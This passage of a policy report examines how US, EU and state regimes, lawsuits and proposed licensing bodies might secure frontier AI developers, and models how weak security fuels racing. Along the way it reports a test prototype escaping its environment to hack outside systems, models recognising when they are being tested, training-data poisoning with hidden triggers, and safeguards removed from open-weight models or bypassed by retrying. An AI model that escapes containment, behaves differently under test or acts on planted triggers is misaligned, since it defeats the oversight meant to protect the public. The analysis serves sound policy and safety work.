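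The complaint's title page lists the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, but not SB 53. A public nuisance is something that unreasonably interferes with the rights of a whole community, such as a factory that pollutes a river. The usual remedy is an order to stop it. If the court accepts that insecure testing is a public nuisance, California would have something like the EU's duty to be secure, without a new law. Courts disagree about how broadly public nuisance law applies. A California appeals court applied it to makers of lead paint in 2017, but Oklahoma's highest court declined to apply it in an opioid case in 2021.

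The claim about misleading statements is more conventional. Under it, voluntary promises like those in the White House accord could have a little legal force once a company tells the public it is keeping them. For example, a company that falsely announced it had hired an auditor might be breaking consumer protection law.

The penalties are harder to predict because they depend on how a court counts violations. The Unfair Competition Law allows up to $2,500 for each one. The total would be at most about $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI, if a court counted only the 80 or so incidents, but it could be enormous if the court counted every customer who saw a misleading statement. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than a penalty of either size.

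OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, and that California's suit appeared to single it out for something every major lab had experienced, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). He has a point about the other labs, since four nonprofits had already sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX together under the same law on 12 November. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists incidents such as an attempt to hack a university library and a false report to the Philadelphia police. Florida also asked a court in September to stop OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight.

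The state's description of its own investigation suggests that relying on lawsuits is risky. The state alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. An inspector with a right of entry could have looked at the logs. Plaintiffs know as much as they do largely because OpenAI published a long technical report on its own failures, which LASST's complaint quotes repeatedly. Other developers' lawyers will have noticed this and may advise their clients to publish less about their own failures.

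Companies can be liable for conduct that no legislator thought to regulate, and investors pay attention to that risk. Duball reports that Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing warned of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". But a company that can't predict which failures courts will punish, or how severely, has little guidance on how much security to buy.

The table applies the four elements of a working security regime to each of these instruments, as of early December 2026.

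| Instrument | Institutional capacity | Security requirements | Verification | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | AI Office, with 36 staff in its evaluation unit | Adequate protection of models and infrastructure; details in the Code | Requests for information, model evaluations, complaints | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; first requests sent, no fine reported |
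| California's SB 53 | Attorney general; emergency office receives reports | Publish a framework and follow it; no minimum level | Companies' reports, whistleblowers, subpoenas | Up to $1 million per violation; no fine reported |
| New York's RAISE Act | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Much like SB 53 | Companies' reports, within 72 hours for incidents | Up to $1 million, then $3 million; starts January 2027 |
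| White House accord | Federal task force without regulatory powers | Four general commitments; companies write the standards | Outside auditors, with no date to finish | None |
| Lawsuits over the break-in | Courts, attorneys general, nonprofits | Older laws on hacking, unfair competition and nuisance | Evidence from subpoenas and companies' own reports | Court orders and civil penalties; no ruling reported |

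## Proposed licensing and certification bodies, and the record of their models

No American official yet has the job of inspecting a frontier developer's security or approving its models before release. Several proposals would change this, each borrowing from an industry that already has such a system. The records of those systems, which cover nuclear plants, aircraft makers, cloud services and stockbrokers, give some idea of how the proposals might work and where they might fail.

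### Government inspectors and security tiers

Mitch and colleagues sketched the strictest proposal, SAFE-AI. Congress would turn an existing office in the Commerce Department into a regulator with its own inspectors. The president would appoint, and the Senate would confirm, a five-member board to oversee the major decisions. The regulator would sort developers by the computing power they use to train their models.

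| Tier | Training compute (operations) | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | More than 10²⁶ | Plan to defend against foreign states, regular audits, break-in tests by government experts |
| 2 | 10²³ to 10²⁶ | Plan to meet baseline controls, yearly audits |
| 3 | Less than 10²³ | Registration, baseline controls, self-certification |

Some rules for the top tier would prescribe particular controls. Others would require a result, such as keeping foreign states' hackers away from model weights, and let the developer decide how to achieve it. The strictest proposal, from Mitch and colleagues, aims for roughly SL3 to SL4, which is below SL5.

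Inspectors would visit data centres, interview staff and compare what they found with the developer's security plan. Experts from the National Security Agency or CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, would try to break in. Developers would have 72 hours to report a serious security incident.

A developer that failed an inspection would first get a deadline, such as 30 days to repair a critical flaw. If it missed the deadline, the fine for a systemic failure might start at $10 million and grow by $5 million a day. After eight days the fine would exceed the $47 million net cost of stronger security in the hypothetical spending example. The study suggests capping total fines at a share of annual revenue, such as 2 percent. But the regulator could also halt training or releases, which would probably worry a frontier developer more than the fines.

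The plan's main weakness is that Tier 3 has no lower limit, so a university group with a small general-purpose model might have to register it. This could overstretch the regulator, as happened at the office that protects US health records, which lost 30 percent of its investigators as complaints rose. When the office began auditing a sample of organisations, it found that many lacked basic safeguards, and in 2024 the health department's inspector general criticised its audits as too narrow. A regulator that oversaw only a handful of frontier developers could avoid being overstretched more easily than one that also had to process thousands of registrations.

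### Nuclear and chemical plants

Nuclear power is the best precedent for SAFE-AI's strongest penalty. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can suspend or revoke the licence that a plant needs to operate. Operators must report performance figures and serious events, and the commission sends more inspectors to plants with repeated problems. There are few enough AI developers for a regulator to know each of them as well as the commission knows its plants.

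But the commission regulates plants that run for decades, and engineers understand their physics. An AI developer may rebuild its training cluster and replace its best model within a year. A licence that described the cluster would need frequent amendments, and each one could delay research. US utilities have completed very few reactors since the 1990s. Critics partly blame the commission's procedures, although cheap natural gas and badly managed construction also contributed.

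Chemical plants had a more flexible system. The government identified high-risk plants partly by the quantity of dangerous chemicals they held, and each of those plants then wrote a security plan for officials to review. SAFE-AI would work similarly, using training compute instead of chemical quantity. Compute is a poorer measure of risk, though. Ten tonnes of chlorine is more dangerous than one tonne, but a model trained with less compute may be more capable than an older one trained with more.

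The chemical programme also depended on Congress to renew its legal authority. Congress let that authority expire in 2023, even though more than 89 million people in the US live or work within two miles of the sites the programme covered. Officials can no longer enforce the rules. An AI regulator with an expiry date in its founding law could lose its authority in the same way, even if it had done nothing wrong.

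### Aviation-style approval and the 737 MAX

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei proposed that the US regulate frontier AI much as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Independent experts would test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If the tests revealed unacceptable risks, the government could block the model's release or reverse it. Developers would also have to protect their weights to a strong standard and test their defences regularly.

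A year earlier, Amodei had favoured laws that only required companies to disclose their safety practices. He says nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 exactly what form the risks would take, so detailed rules might have created pointless work and missed the real dangers. He thinks the evidence is now clear enough for binding rules, largely because of the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

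Aviation is an attractive model because it became very safe under strict regulation. US airlines went almost 16 years, from February 2009 to January 2025, without a major fatal crash. However, the rules behind that record came from decades of investigating accidents, and AI regulators would start with much less experience.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows how approval can fail. The FAA lets manufacturers' employees do much of the certification work on its behalf because it lacks the staff and specialist knowledge to do it all. MCAS, part of the MAX's flight-control software, could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor. Boeing made MCAS more powerful during development, but FAA officials who needed to know this were not fully informed. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS before two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people. Congress responded in 2020 by giving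 the FAA more control over the company employees who certify aircraft.

Amodei's testers would not work for the developer, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. He would let the government either run the tests itself or authorise private organisations to run them. But the FAA also knew too little about the product to notice what was missing, and private testers alone wouldn't solve that problem. A regulator would need some testers of its own, even if private firms did most of the testing.

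Approval before release also comes too late for some security failures. A release permit would not have covered the prototype that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. In aviation, a manufacturer needs an experimental certificate before it can fly a prototype, a rule that Amodei's list doesn't include. The AI equivalent would be a permit for the test environment, which a developer would need before testing a model's ability to hack.

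### Security as a condition of federal contracts

The government could also use its buying power, as in Mitch and colleagues' SecureAI plan, under which federal agencies could buy AI only from developers with a security authorisation. The White House budget office could start the programme with a policy memo, without waiting for Congress, so a later administration could also cancel it quickly.

The plan would extend FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal use. A model would need security between SL1 and SL3 to handle personnel records, SL4 for law-enforcement data, and SL5 to analyse Secret or Top Secret files. An accredited assessor would test the developer, and an authorisation might last two years.

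SecureAI would close a gap in the current system. Agencies can already use OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through approved cloud services, but the developers don't have to apply the full set of federal controls to the systems they use to build those models. The approval therefore has the same limit as an ISO certificate that covers only the customer product. SecureAI would cover development because someone who tampered with a model during training could make it mislead the officials who later relied on it.

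FedRAMP has struggled to keep up with applications, and some agencies have used unapproved services rather than wait. Agencies would be even more tempted to do this with AI, since a model might be out of date after a year's wait for approval.

The SL5 requirement would add to that temptation. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't promise SL5, so the government would have to keep their models away from classified files or make exceptions. It would probably make exceptions, at least at first. The government might use the requirement better by offering contracts that pay for isolated data centres and give developers several years to build them.

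SecureAI also covers only developers that want federal business. Some small firms already avoid defence work because of its security rules. A large AI developer could more easily afford to comply, but it might still turn down federal work if the controls slowed its research and most of its customers were private companies.

### An industry body modelled on FINRA

Developers could instead run a certifier themselves. In Mitch and colleagues' version, government officials would attend but not vote. Joining would be voluntary, but members would have to accept the body's standards and undergo outside audits. A public register would list the certified models, and a developer that ignored problems could lose its certificate.

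In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, argued in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that AI with all the brain's cognitive abilities was probably only a few years away. He wants a US-led body to set standards for frontier models, based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American stockbrokers. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), developers would at first share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Hassabis hoped the body could start work before the end of 2026.

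The industry would pay for the body, whose tests would later become mandatory, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says nobody in the world knows what happens next*. Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026) reports that the body could coordinate a slowdown in development if the tests revealed major risks. A developer would then no longer have to slow down alone while its rivals caught up. Government supervision would also help, since competitors that privately agreed to slow down could be breaking antitrust law.

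Other executives supported the idea, including OpenAI's Sam Altman and Microsoft's Satya Nadella, according to Peers in *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support*. Within three days of Hassabis's essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a proposal based on FINRA, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. The accord that companies signed at the White House in September instead left each company to hire its own auditor.

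According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei and Hassabis mainly disagree about whether the government should be the sole final referee. Amodei wants a federal agency that can block releases from its first day. Hassabis wants an industry-funded body under federal oversight.

FINRA writes and enforces rules, licenses brokers and settles disputes. It is a private non-profit funded by its members' fees and supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), as Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains. Federal law requires almost every broker that deals with the public to join, so a broker that FINRA expels loses its business. This compulsory membership is the main source of FINRA's power, and Hassabis's body would lack it during its voluntary phase.

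FINRA has also missed large frauds. In 2009 a review for its board found that examiners had received several warnings about Allen Stanford, who ran a $7 billion fraud. The examiners held back partly because they were unsure whether their rules covered what he was selling. Bernard Madoff's brokerage was also a FINRA member, but he ran his fraud through an advisory business outside FINRA's authority. The SEC missed both frauds for years, so self-regulation was not the only problem.

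These cases suggest that the body's scope would matter as much as its independence. If it reviewed only the models developers submitted before release, it would miss a training cluster with poor access controls or a prototype still in testing. Thirty days might be enough to test what a model can do, but even the lightest audit that Brundage and colleagues propose could take several months.

Funding could be a bigger problem for an AI body than it is for FINRA. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms and could easily survive the loss of one. An AI body might get most of its money from five or six developers, and any of them could threaten to leave as long as membership was voluntary.

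### Payment cards and the electric grid

The payment-card industry shows that a private standard can be enforced if its backers control something businesses need. A shop that ignores the standard may have to pay its bank penalties and can lose the right to accept cards. Mitch and colleagues conclude that industry-led systems ultimately depend on government power, but that conclusion fits the grid better than payment cards.

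AI has no obvious equivalent of the card networks. Suppliers of chips and cloud computing could refuse to serve an insecure developer, but several have invested in developers or build their own models. Control over members also does not guarantee good checks, as the card industry's unreliable scanners showed.

The electric industry wrote voluntary standards for the grid after a 1965 blackout cut power to more than 30 million people in the US and Canada. Congress made them binding in 2005, two years after an even larger blackout. The industry still drafts the standards, and a federal commission approves and enforces them.

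This arrangement uses the industry's knowledge without relying on its goodwill, but the companies that draft the rules may keep them fairly mild. A 2019 government review found that the grid standards did not fully cover the cybersecurity practices that NIST recommends. The standards also became binding only after 40 years and a second major blackout. If Hassabis's body is to follow the grid's example, it would be safer for a law to set from the start when the voluntary phase will end.

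### How the options rank

Mitch and colleagues compared their three regimes with a fourth option, in which companies regulate themselves and the government helps with threat intelligence, standards and security testing.

| Option | Level of security | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards (SAFE-AI) | High | High | High |
| Condition of federal purchasing (SecureAI) | Medium | Medium | Medium |
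| Industry-run certification | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

These ratings are the researchers' judgments, because they lacked data showing which regime produces the best security. They also interviewed relatively few current employees of AI developers, who would know most about the burden.

The case for industry leadership is somewhat stronger than it appears from the table. Engineers who help write a rule may take it more seriously, while companies under a government regime may treat compliance as a formality. Developers may also know when a cheap control would stop more attacks than an expensive one. But a company that feels no pressure to join can ignore even good rules. The table does not include the grid's model, in which industry drafts the rules and the federal government enforces them. That model might achieve better compliance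 than a purely private certifier, with less friction than SAFE-AI.

### The FRONTIER Act

The main AI safety bill before Congress, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), uses licensed private inspectors. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the House in July. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and imposes greater duties on larger companies.

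| Developer | Revenue over three years | AI spending over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; yearly outside audit of whether it did |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | The same, plus a licensed verifier that judges whether the framework is good enough |

The verifier would have to report at least every six months and send each report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company could not suppress an unfavourable report before officials saw it. Developers would still hire their own verifiers, the arrangement that went so badly in Gujarat. But the Commerce Department would license verifiers and would have to revoke a verifier's licence if the models it had verified turned out to be too dangerous, unless the verifier had identified the problem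 and recommended an adequate remedy.

For security, the bill improves on California's law in three ways. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for developers' frameworks, which would have to cover the protection of weights, whereas California sets no minimum. Developers would have to report stolen weights or loss of control over a model within 72 hours, even if nobody had been hurt. Fines could reach $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a new violation, so a violation that continued for a year could cost a developer $365 million.

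It has some odd gaps. A company with billions from investors but nothing to sell would not count as large, however capable its models were, so it would have to report incidents but could skip the framework and the audits. The Commerce Department could raise the compute threshold but not lower it, so if developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, officials could not extend the rules to them without a new law.

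The verifiers' test is also hard to apply, because they would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A verifier could reasonably accept a higher chance of disaster from a model that might cure diseases than from one that writes advertisements. Wasil and colleagues' fixed limits on risk would not allow that difference, but those limits are no easier to apply.

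The bill would also give the Commerce Secretary emergency power to suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*.

Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support a bill that overrode state AI laws, according to LawAI, which published a legal commentary on an earlier draft. Trahan wrote that the announcement of Mythos's hacking abilities had helped persuade her. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported in June that industry, civil society and labour groups opposed that earlier draft. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026), the advocacy group ARI called the July version better but not good enough.

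LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune have been preparing a separate bill. In September, Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, cited sources who thought it was the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. Disagreements with Anthropic then put it on hold, according to a Punchbowl report cited in Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close* (2026).

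### Anthropic's leaked draft

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) reported that the bill would let the government block a model that imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could block a model, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

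Amodei had called for an agency like the FAA only four months earlier. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX by emergency order, without needing a judge's approval, three days after the second crash. Many other countries had already grounded it. Under a rule like the one in Anthropic's draft, the agency would have had to spend some of those three days preparing a court case.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, points out that the court would have to consider the harm an order might do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model in use. He also thinks the draft would probably make court orders against models harder to get than they are under existing law, because it would stop state courts and legislatures from suspending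 models over catastrophic risks.

The draft is also weak on evaluators. It requires outside evaluation, but the evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available". The Gujarat trial of pollution auditors supports his prediction.

On security, however, Hashim prefers Anthropic's draft to the FRONTIER Act. He thinks the draft has good provisions on how companies protect themselves, and unlike the FRONTIER Act, it has ways of handling containment failures and automated AI research. Congress could combine these provisions with licensed verifiers.

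Anthropic also had a reason to want a court involved. In his essay, Amodei asks for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, and Hashim writes that the executive branch has already targeted the company. A regulator that can stop a product overnight could use that power to punish a critic of the president. Letting the government suspend a model for a week or two while a judge reviewed the evidence would limit this danger and still keep the model out of use during the case.

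Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He added that the draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, accepts that a company might not ask for its ideal law, but worries that lawmakers will start negotiations from a weak draft.

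### Incumbents, foreign rivals and slow rules

Critics of strict regulation argue that it protects established companies. When Amodei published his proposal, Axios predicted in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) that people would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. Some evidence supports the general concern, since small firms without security teams have struggled with the rules for defence contractors.

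Size thresholds address much of the objection that licensing favors established developers over newcomers. A start-up would be far below the FRONTIER Act's limits, and a company that spends $10 billion on AI can afford a verifier. The objection also fits Anthropic's leaked draft poorly, because new rivals could easily afford self-certified evaluators and cheap audits. It is stronger against an industry-run body, where established developers would write the standards that newcomers had to meet. Seats for independent experts would help, as would a federal agency that could reject a standard.

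Another objection is that American rules would help foreign rivals. If US developers have to wait for approval and isolate their networks while Chinese developers don't, the latter may catch up. This is a serious argument against slow approvals, but a weaker one against rules that protect weights, because a foreign competitor that can copy a model doesn't need to catch up by itself. The US could lose its lead faster through weak security than through a few months of extra work.

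The rules would also be only partly enforceable against foreign companies. A Chinese developer that sells its models in the US could lose those sales, but one that releases its weights for anyone to download would be very hard to fine. Hassabis wants his US-led body to have international reach, which would require other governments to cooperate.

The hardest objection is that the rules will be out of date before they take effect. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the first rules. Once the first verifier got its licence, the largest developers would have another year to hire one. Amodei worries that current policy is already at least a year behind the technology.

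Sponsors can write a law that is easier to update. The FRONTIER Act would require officials to review the minimum requirements for frameworks every year and to revoke a verifier's licence if its methods became obsolete. Anthropic's draft would override state laws and leave any stricter standard to Congress. Nat Purser of AVERI replied that a law that displaces state rules should at least create a federal system "that can evolve in time".

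Rules that require a result also last longer than lists of controls. A duty to keep foreign states from copying model weights would still make sense after attackers changed their methods, while a list of approved encryption products might not. But to judge whether a developer has achieved the result, a regulator must hire people who know how to break into a data centre and pay them enough to stay.

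## Whether putting capability ahead of security makes AI less safe

Licences, inspections and isolated networks would cost developers money and slow them down. These measures are justified only if weak security makes AI more dangerous. The table grades the evidence for the five main arguments that it does. "Observed" means that something has happened, in the world or in an experiment. "Modelled" means that it follows from the assumptions of a mathematical model, and "conjectured" means that the reasoning is plausible but untested.

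| Argument | Premises | Conclusion | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost safeguards | Someone can steal the weights. Whoever has them can remove the safeguards. The model can then do harm that the thief could not do otherwise. | Theft gives dangerous abilities to people whom nobody monitors. | Removing safeguards: observed. Stealing a frontier model: conjectured. |
| Lost lead | A developer with a lead can afford to slow down for safety work. Theft hands its model to rivals. | Theft makes the leader less careful. | Modelled |
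| Dangerous tests | Testers sometimes have to let a model try dangerous things. Some test environments leak. | The tests harm outsiders. | Observed |
| Hidden tampering | An attacker can change how a model behaves. Ordinary tests miss the change. | A developer may release a sabotaged model. | In experiments: observed. At a frontier developer: conjectured. |
| Missing trust | Developers would slow down if they knew their rivals would too. They can't check. | Everyone goes faster than they would like. | Modelled |

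All five arguments also depend on the premise that the developer could have prevented the harm by giving security a higher priority. This is easy to believe when a contractor leaves a test environment connected to the internet, but harder when a foreign state mounts a top-priority operation, because a developer can't reach SL5 quickly however much it spends.

### Stolen weights and missing safeguards

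A company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor how people use it, ban users, repair safeguards and withdraw the model. It can do none of this with a copy that someone else holds. No theft of a frontier model's weights had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025, but open-weight models, which anyone can download, give a good idea of what would happen after one.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking ability of two open-weight models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the models' safeguards barely hindered the testing. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by trying again.

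More elaborate protections also fail. Researchers have tried to make open models "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, but Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*, cite studies in which training a model on fewer than 100 examples reversed the unlearning. They also report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. People have removed safeguards, and serious harm has followed, but only with models that developers chose to publish.

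It is less clear how much more a thief could do than an ordinary user, because attackers also get past the safeguards of models they haven't stolen. Prompt injection, which uses specially written inputs to get around a model's safeguards, succeeds about half the time when attackers have ten attempts. But a thief needs to remove the safeguards only once, while someone attacking a model on its developer's servers has to keep succeeding as the developer watches and makes repairs.

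### The race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the argument about a lost lead as a mathematical model in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so taking precautions reduces a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

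A team gets 1 point if it builds a successful AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, where *e* is the team's enmity towards its rivals. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by *Δ*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake it only by choosing a safety level just below *s* − *Δ*. Overtaking is therefore worth about *s* − *Δ* to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The follower has no reason to overtake if *s* is at most *Δ*/*e*, so the leader chooses *s* = *Δ*/*e*, or complete safety if *Δ*/*e* is more than 1.

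With a lead of 0.4 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, and the risk of disaster is 20 percent. Armstrong and colleagues did not model theft, but their formula can be used to work out its effect. If the follower steals enough to cut the lead to 0.1, the leader's safety level falls to 0.2 and the risk rises to 80 percent. If the follower catches up completely, neither team takes any precautions.

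Theft could also add a competitor. When *μ* and enmity both equal 1 and every team's capability is public, the average risk is 67 percent with two teams and 75 percent with three.

### The assumptions behind the race model

These percentages depend heavily on how much a team gains by skipping precautions, and they are not forecasts. When *μ* is 1, skipping all precautions helps a team as much as the difference in skill between the best and worst possible teams. When *μ* is 4, skill matters much more, and the average risk for the same two teams falls from 67 to 23 percent.

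Armstrong and colleagues also assume that each team chooses its safety level once and that the race ends with the first powerful AI. Real developers release one AI system after another and can adjust their safety level after an accident. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model also assumes a disaster hurts every team equally. A developer that expected outsiders to suffer most of the damage would take even more risk than the model predicts.

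*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) describes a later model in which, unlike in the earlier one, a team that ignores safety may be caught. Customers then refuse its product, and it earns nothing from that round. Enforceable security would add roughly this risk to the race.

The model's result about theft depends most on the assumption that the leader spends its whole lead on safety. The leader has no reason to do anything else in the model, because winning by a large margin is worth no more than winning narrowly. A real company might use a six-month lead to sell more products or to get nine months ahead. Anthropic's delay in November 2026 suggests that developers sometimes slow down for safety, but one case doesn't establish how they usually behave.

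*Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes a similar argument without assuming a single winner. Safety researchers learn by studying existing models, so they have less time to learn about each level of capability if developers race through it. If each level lasts six months instead of twelve, researchers will probably know less about it when the next one arrives.

Economists have built many models of this kind, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) calls competitive underinvestment in safety a familiar mechanism. The agreement among these models is only moderately reassuring, because models with similar assumptions tend to reach similar conclusions whether or not companies behave as the models describe. We know of no case in which a developer lost control of its model weights and then cut back on safety work.

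### Tests that harm outsiders

To find out whether a model can break into computers, testers have to let it try. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) notes that testing for other dangerous capabilities may also require dangerous activity, such as some tasks involved in developing weapons.

The 2026 incidents at OpenAI and other developers showed that such tests can harm outsiders. This is the only one of the five arguments in which every step has happened at a frontier developer. The reported damage was to computer systems rather than people, so the potential severity of a future escape is still conjecture.

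The incidents are a reason to improve isolation, not to run fewer tests, because a developer that skipped the tests would release the same model without knowing what it could do.

But isolation can make a test less informative. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and a sealed network full of invented companies may be fairly easy to recognise as a test. The practice networks AISI used in July 2026 also had no active defenders, unlike a well-protected company's network. Testers can make networks more realistic by adding real software and more connections, but each addition may give the model another way out.

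### Models that someone has secretly altered

An attacker can also change how a model behaves without stealing its weights. Research that Bengio and colleagues cited in 2025 found that as few as 250 malicious documents in a model's training data can make it misbehave when a prompt contains a hidden trigger. Some studies suggest that the attack takes few resources regardless of the model's size.

Testers are unlikely to find a well-chosen trigger by chance. If the trigger is a string of ten letters, there are about 141 trillion possibilities, and a tester who checked a million a second would need about four and a half years to try them all. Inspecting the training data or the model's internal workings might work better, but neither method is reliable yet.

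These results come from experiments. To sabotage a frontier model, an attacker would also need a trigger that survives all the later stages of training and a way to use it after release. An insider with access to the weights or training data could overcome these obstacles more easily than an outsider.

Better security would prevent only some of this tampering. A developer can record where its data came from and require two people to approve changes, which should make sabotage by an employee much harder. Access controls don't stop someone from putting 250 documents on public websites and waiting for the developer to collect them, so the developer would also need to screen the data.

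### Rivals that cannot check each other

Developers that want to slow down together need a way to know that the others have slowed down too. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can each choose any pace at every moment, from a pause to full speed. Safety research advances steadily, and when the better of the two firms' models gets ahead of it, there is a risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits.

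If that risk is high enough, the firms hold back without government intervention, only to protect their profits. If it is low, they race. At levels in between, both racing and restraint are stable, and each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

Secrecy makes a joint pause harder to maintain. If a firm can work on a new model for several months before its rival finds out, it can build a larger lead, so breaking the pause becomes more tempting.

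Armstrong and colleagues reached the seemingly opposite conclusion that teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. The table gives the average risk of disaster in their model for two teams when *μ* is 1.

| What the teams know | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 67% | 42% |

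The results differ mainly because the 2026 model lets firms respond to each other and the 2013 model doesn't. Teams in the 2013 model choose once, so a leader that learns its rival is close can only cut its precautions. Firms in the 2026 model watch each other, so they can punish a rival that breaks a pause. The 2026 model is more realistic on this point because developers do respond to one another.

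Both papers are about information on capability, but the argument about trust also needs information on security. Even if two companies kept to a joint pause, it could fail if a third company stole one of their models and continued developing it. Each would therefore want to know how well the other guarded its weights, which is much harder to observe than a model's abilities.

Fudenberg and Koh's result also depends on the firms losing everything in a disaster. Outsiders would bear much of the harm from stolen weights, so the two firms could face little risk themselves and race even when the risk to society is high. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms took social losses into account, which fines and liability are meant to make them do.

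### Open-weight models only months behind

The main objection to worrying about theft is that a criminal who waits can soon download a similar model for free. In July 2026, AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. Its latest estimate is that this gap has broadly held. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, and that the model performs about as well on three practice networks as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, a model from June.

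Other estimates are close to this. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases its estimate on a separate index of hacking ability. For general capability, the research organisation Epoch AI found an average gap of four months since January 2026.

Open-weight models are also cheap. AISI put the cost of one long run on a practice network at about $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for the Anthropic models they matched or approached. A criminal gang that needs only a model that is fairly good at hacking has little reason to plan a difficult theft.

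But models can improve a great deal in a few months. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported on a joint UK–US assessment in July, in which Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent overall and leading US models averaged 76.2 percent. Someone who stole one of those US models that month would have had a far better tool for cyberattacks than anyone using Kimi K3.

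AISI measured the gap between released models, but developers use more capable models internally, and a thief inside the company could take one. The head start from theft could therefore be longer than four to seven months. AISI also warns that its results apply only to hacking. They don't establish how far open-weight models trail in biology, where a few months without safeguards could matter more.

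A short gap between the leader and its competitors also weakens the argument about a lost lead. If competitors are only five months behind, theft can shorten the lead by at most about five months, unless it reveals how to build the next model. But in the race model, the leader's precautions depend entirely on its lead, so losing even a short lead would affect them.

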